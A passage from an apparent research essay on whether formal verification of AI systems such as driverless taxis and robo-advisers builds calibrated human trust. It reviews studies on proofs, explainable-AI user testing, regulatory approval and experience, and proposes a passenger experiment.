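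Salehi Fathabadi, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, blames this separation for what she calls the trust-safety divide. She argues that mathematical assurances "consistently fail to translate into human trust in robots" because almost nobody outside the field can read them. For example, a railway operator doesn't understand temporal logic, and a regulator's inspector struggles with a theorem prover's output.

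Proofs are hard to read, as the experiments on formal specifications showed. But her figures don't show that proofs fail to produce trust. She cites an Edelman survey in which 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI, and a McKinsey survey in which 91% of organisations doubted that they were ready to use AI safely. Neither figure compares verified systems with unverified ones. Businesses probably use very little formally verified AI, so people's discomfort could just as well reflect a lack of proofs.

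Her examples don't settle the matter either. She describes train operators overriding a verified control system because they don't understand its decisions, but only as something that may happen. She also mentions verified medical robots that clinicians were slow to accept. She cites two articles for her cases of resistance, one on machine ethics and the other on practical problems in evaluating trust in robots.

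The robo-adviser experiment is better evidence for her view, since its proof did not raise trust. The experiment tested only one imaginary product, though, and people read a warning about what the proof left out. The result supports the claim that proofs don't automatically create trust, but not the claim that they consistently fail to.

In a later paper, Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, warns of "certification theatre", in which a system passes formal requirements that don't address people's concerns. She also argues that engineers should stop treating trust as fixed and should verify that it changes appropriately. Simplified, her formula is

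always(user receives evidence → eventually(user's trust adapts by the agreed criteria)).

If a taxi brakes late, for example, its passenger's trust should fall, then recover after a run of good rides. This is close to calibration over time. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula would still hold if the passenger's trust took ten years to change.

A larger difficulty is that engineers can prove how a taxi responds to evidence, but not how its passenger responds. That would require a model of the passenger, which would be only as good as the experiments behind it, so the proposal depends on the kind of data that is missing. Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges that the paper contains no empirical validation.

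She wants the people whom a system affects to help choose which properties engineers verify, and this could also improve the experiment. Experimenters could ask passengers what they most want a taxi never to do, then prove the closest property they can. If that guarantee still had no effect on trust, there would be less reason to think it was because passengers didn't care about the property.

### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

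Even research on explanation often doesn't test explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers.

| Papers on explainable AI | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All papers found | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract contains terms for human testing | 253 | 1.39% |
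| Of these, on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Of these, reports a test with people | 128 | 0.70% |

The true share is probably much higher than 0.7%. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search could miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 60 participants". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%, but the error may be larger. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated a method with users. Of two smaller reviews, one found user testing in 8 of 25 papers and the other found it in none of 23.

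The quality of the tests is a separate problem. Of the 128 papers, thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously bad explanation. Neither kind of test can show whether people trust a system when they should.

Still, these numbers don't fully explain why nobody has run the combined experiment, since researchers have run at least 128 studies with people and could have run one more. A more likely reason is that researchers usually test methods they have invented. Someone with a new way of explaining a neural network wants to know whether it works better than existing ones, and adding a guarantee or raising the stakes would make that harder to see.

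The cost of recruiting participants probably doesn't deter researchers. Tausch and colleagues paid each participant €3.07. Even at €10 each, paying the 1,548 participants in the experiment proposed above would cost about €15,500. Building the simulation and proving a property of it would take more time and a wider range of skills than recruiting.

### Slow publication

By the time a study appears, a company may have replaced the system studied or, as with Claude Code's permission requests, changed the default setting that determines how people use it. Bracic and colleagues finished their survey on 1 January 2025 and published it 14 months later. Tausch and colleagues collected their last answers five days after that and posted their paper in September.

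This is a good reason not to build the experiment around a particular product. It matters less for a question about people, such as whether they think a guarantee covers a car that the sensors miss, because a new version of the taxi's software won't by itself correct that misunderstanding. People's answers may still change as driverless taxis become familiar, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment every few years.

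### Could people learn to trust without such experiments?

Perhaps the missing experiment matters less than this suggests. Most people who fly have never read a proof about the aircraft's autopilot. They have flown before, they know others who have, and they assume that a regulator checked the aircraft. Driverless taxis may become ordinary in the same way.

There is evidence for each part of this reply. News of a gain or a loss changed people's trust in FinBot far more than a proof did. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* cites an experiment by Albayram and colleagues in which a system made promises, and people then adjusted their trust to how reliable it turned out to be. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made people 11.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit that used medical AI, and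 a clinician's presence added 18.4 points.

Other people's experience may have less influence. Ashoori and Weisz also varied whether information about the AI's decisions for other people would be available. Its availability raised trustworthiness from 2.2 to 2.3, while information about training and testing raised it from 2.0 to 2.4. But reading that such records exist is a weak substitute for hearing a friend describe a ride, so personal recommendations could matter more than this comparison suggests.

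The US Department of Transportation's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) summarises a German survey that distinguished three kinds of trust: a general inclination to trust, trust learned from experience, and trust that depends on the situation. Situational trust in the technology had the most influence on people's willingness to take a risk with a driverless taxi. Most respondents had probably never ridden in one, so the survey can't show how much experience would change their minds.

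The reply is probably right about how most people will come to use these systems, but it is less informative about whether they will trust the right ones. A commuter can learn little about rare accidents from her own rides and her friends' rides, and an update can change the taxi after they have all formed an opinion.

Regulators can assess things that passengers can't, but their approval may also reassure people who don't know what it covers. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, had the same effect as FDA approval, though participants weren't told what either had checked. Participants also compared approved and unapproved systems side by side, which probably made approval more noticeable than it would be in a clinic.

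Regulators would need the experiment's results if they had to decide what taxi firms may tell passengers. Suppose a firm wants to advertise that its taxis "never accelerate towards a detected car". Engineers can tell the regulator whether the statement is true, but only a test with passengers can show whether passengers overlook the word "detected". It would be better to run that test before a taxi hits a car that its sensors missed.
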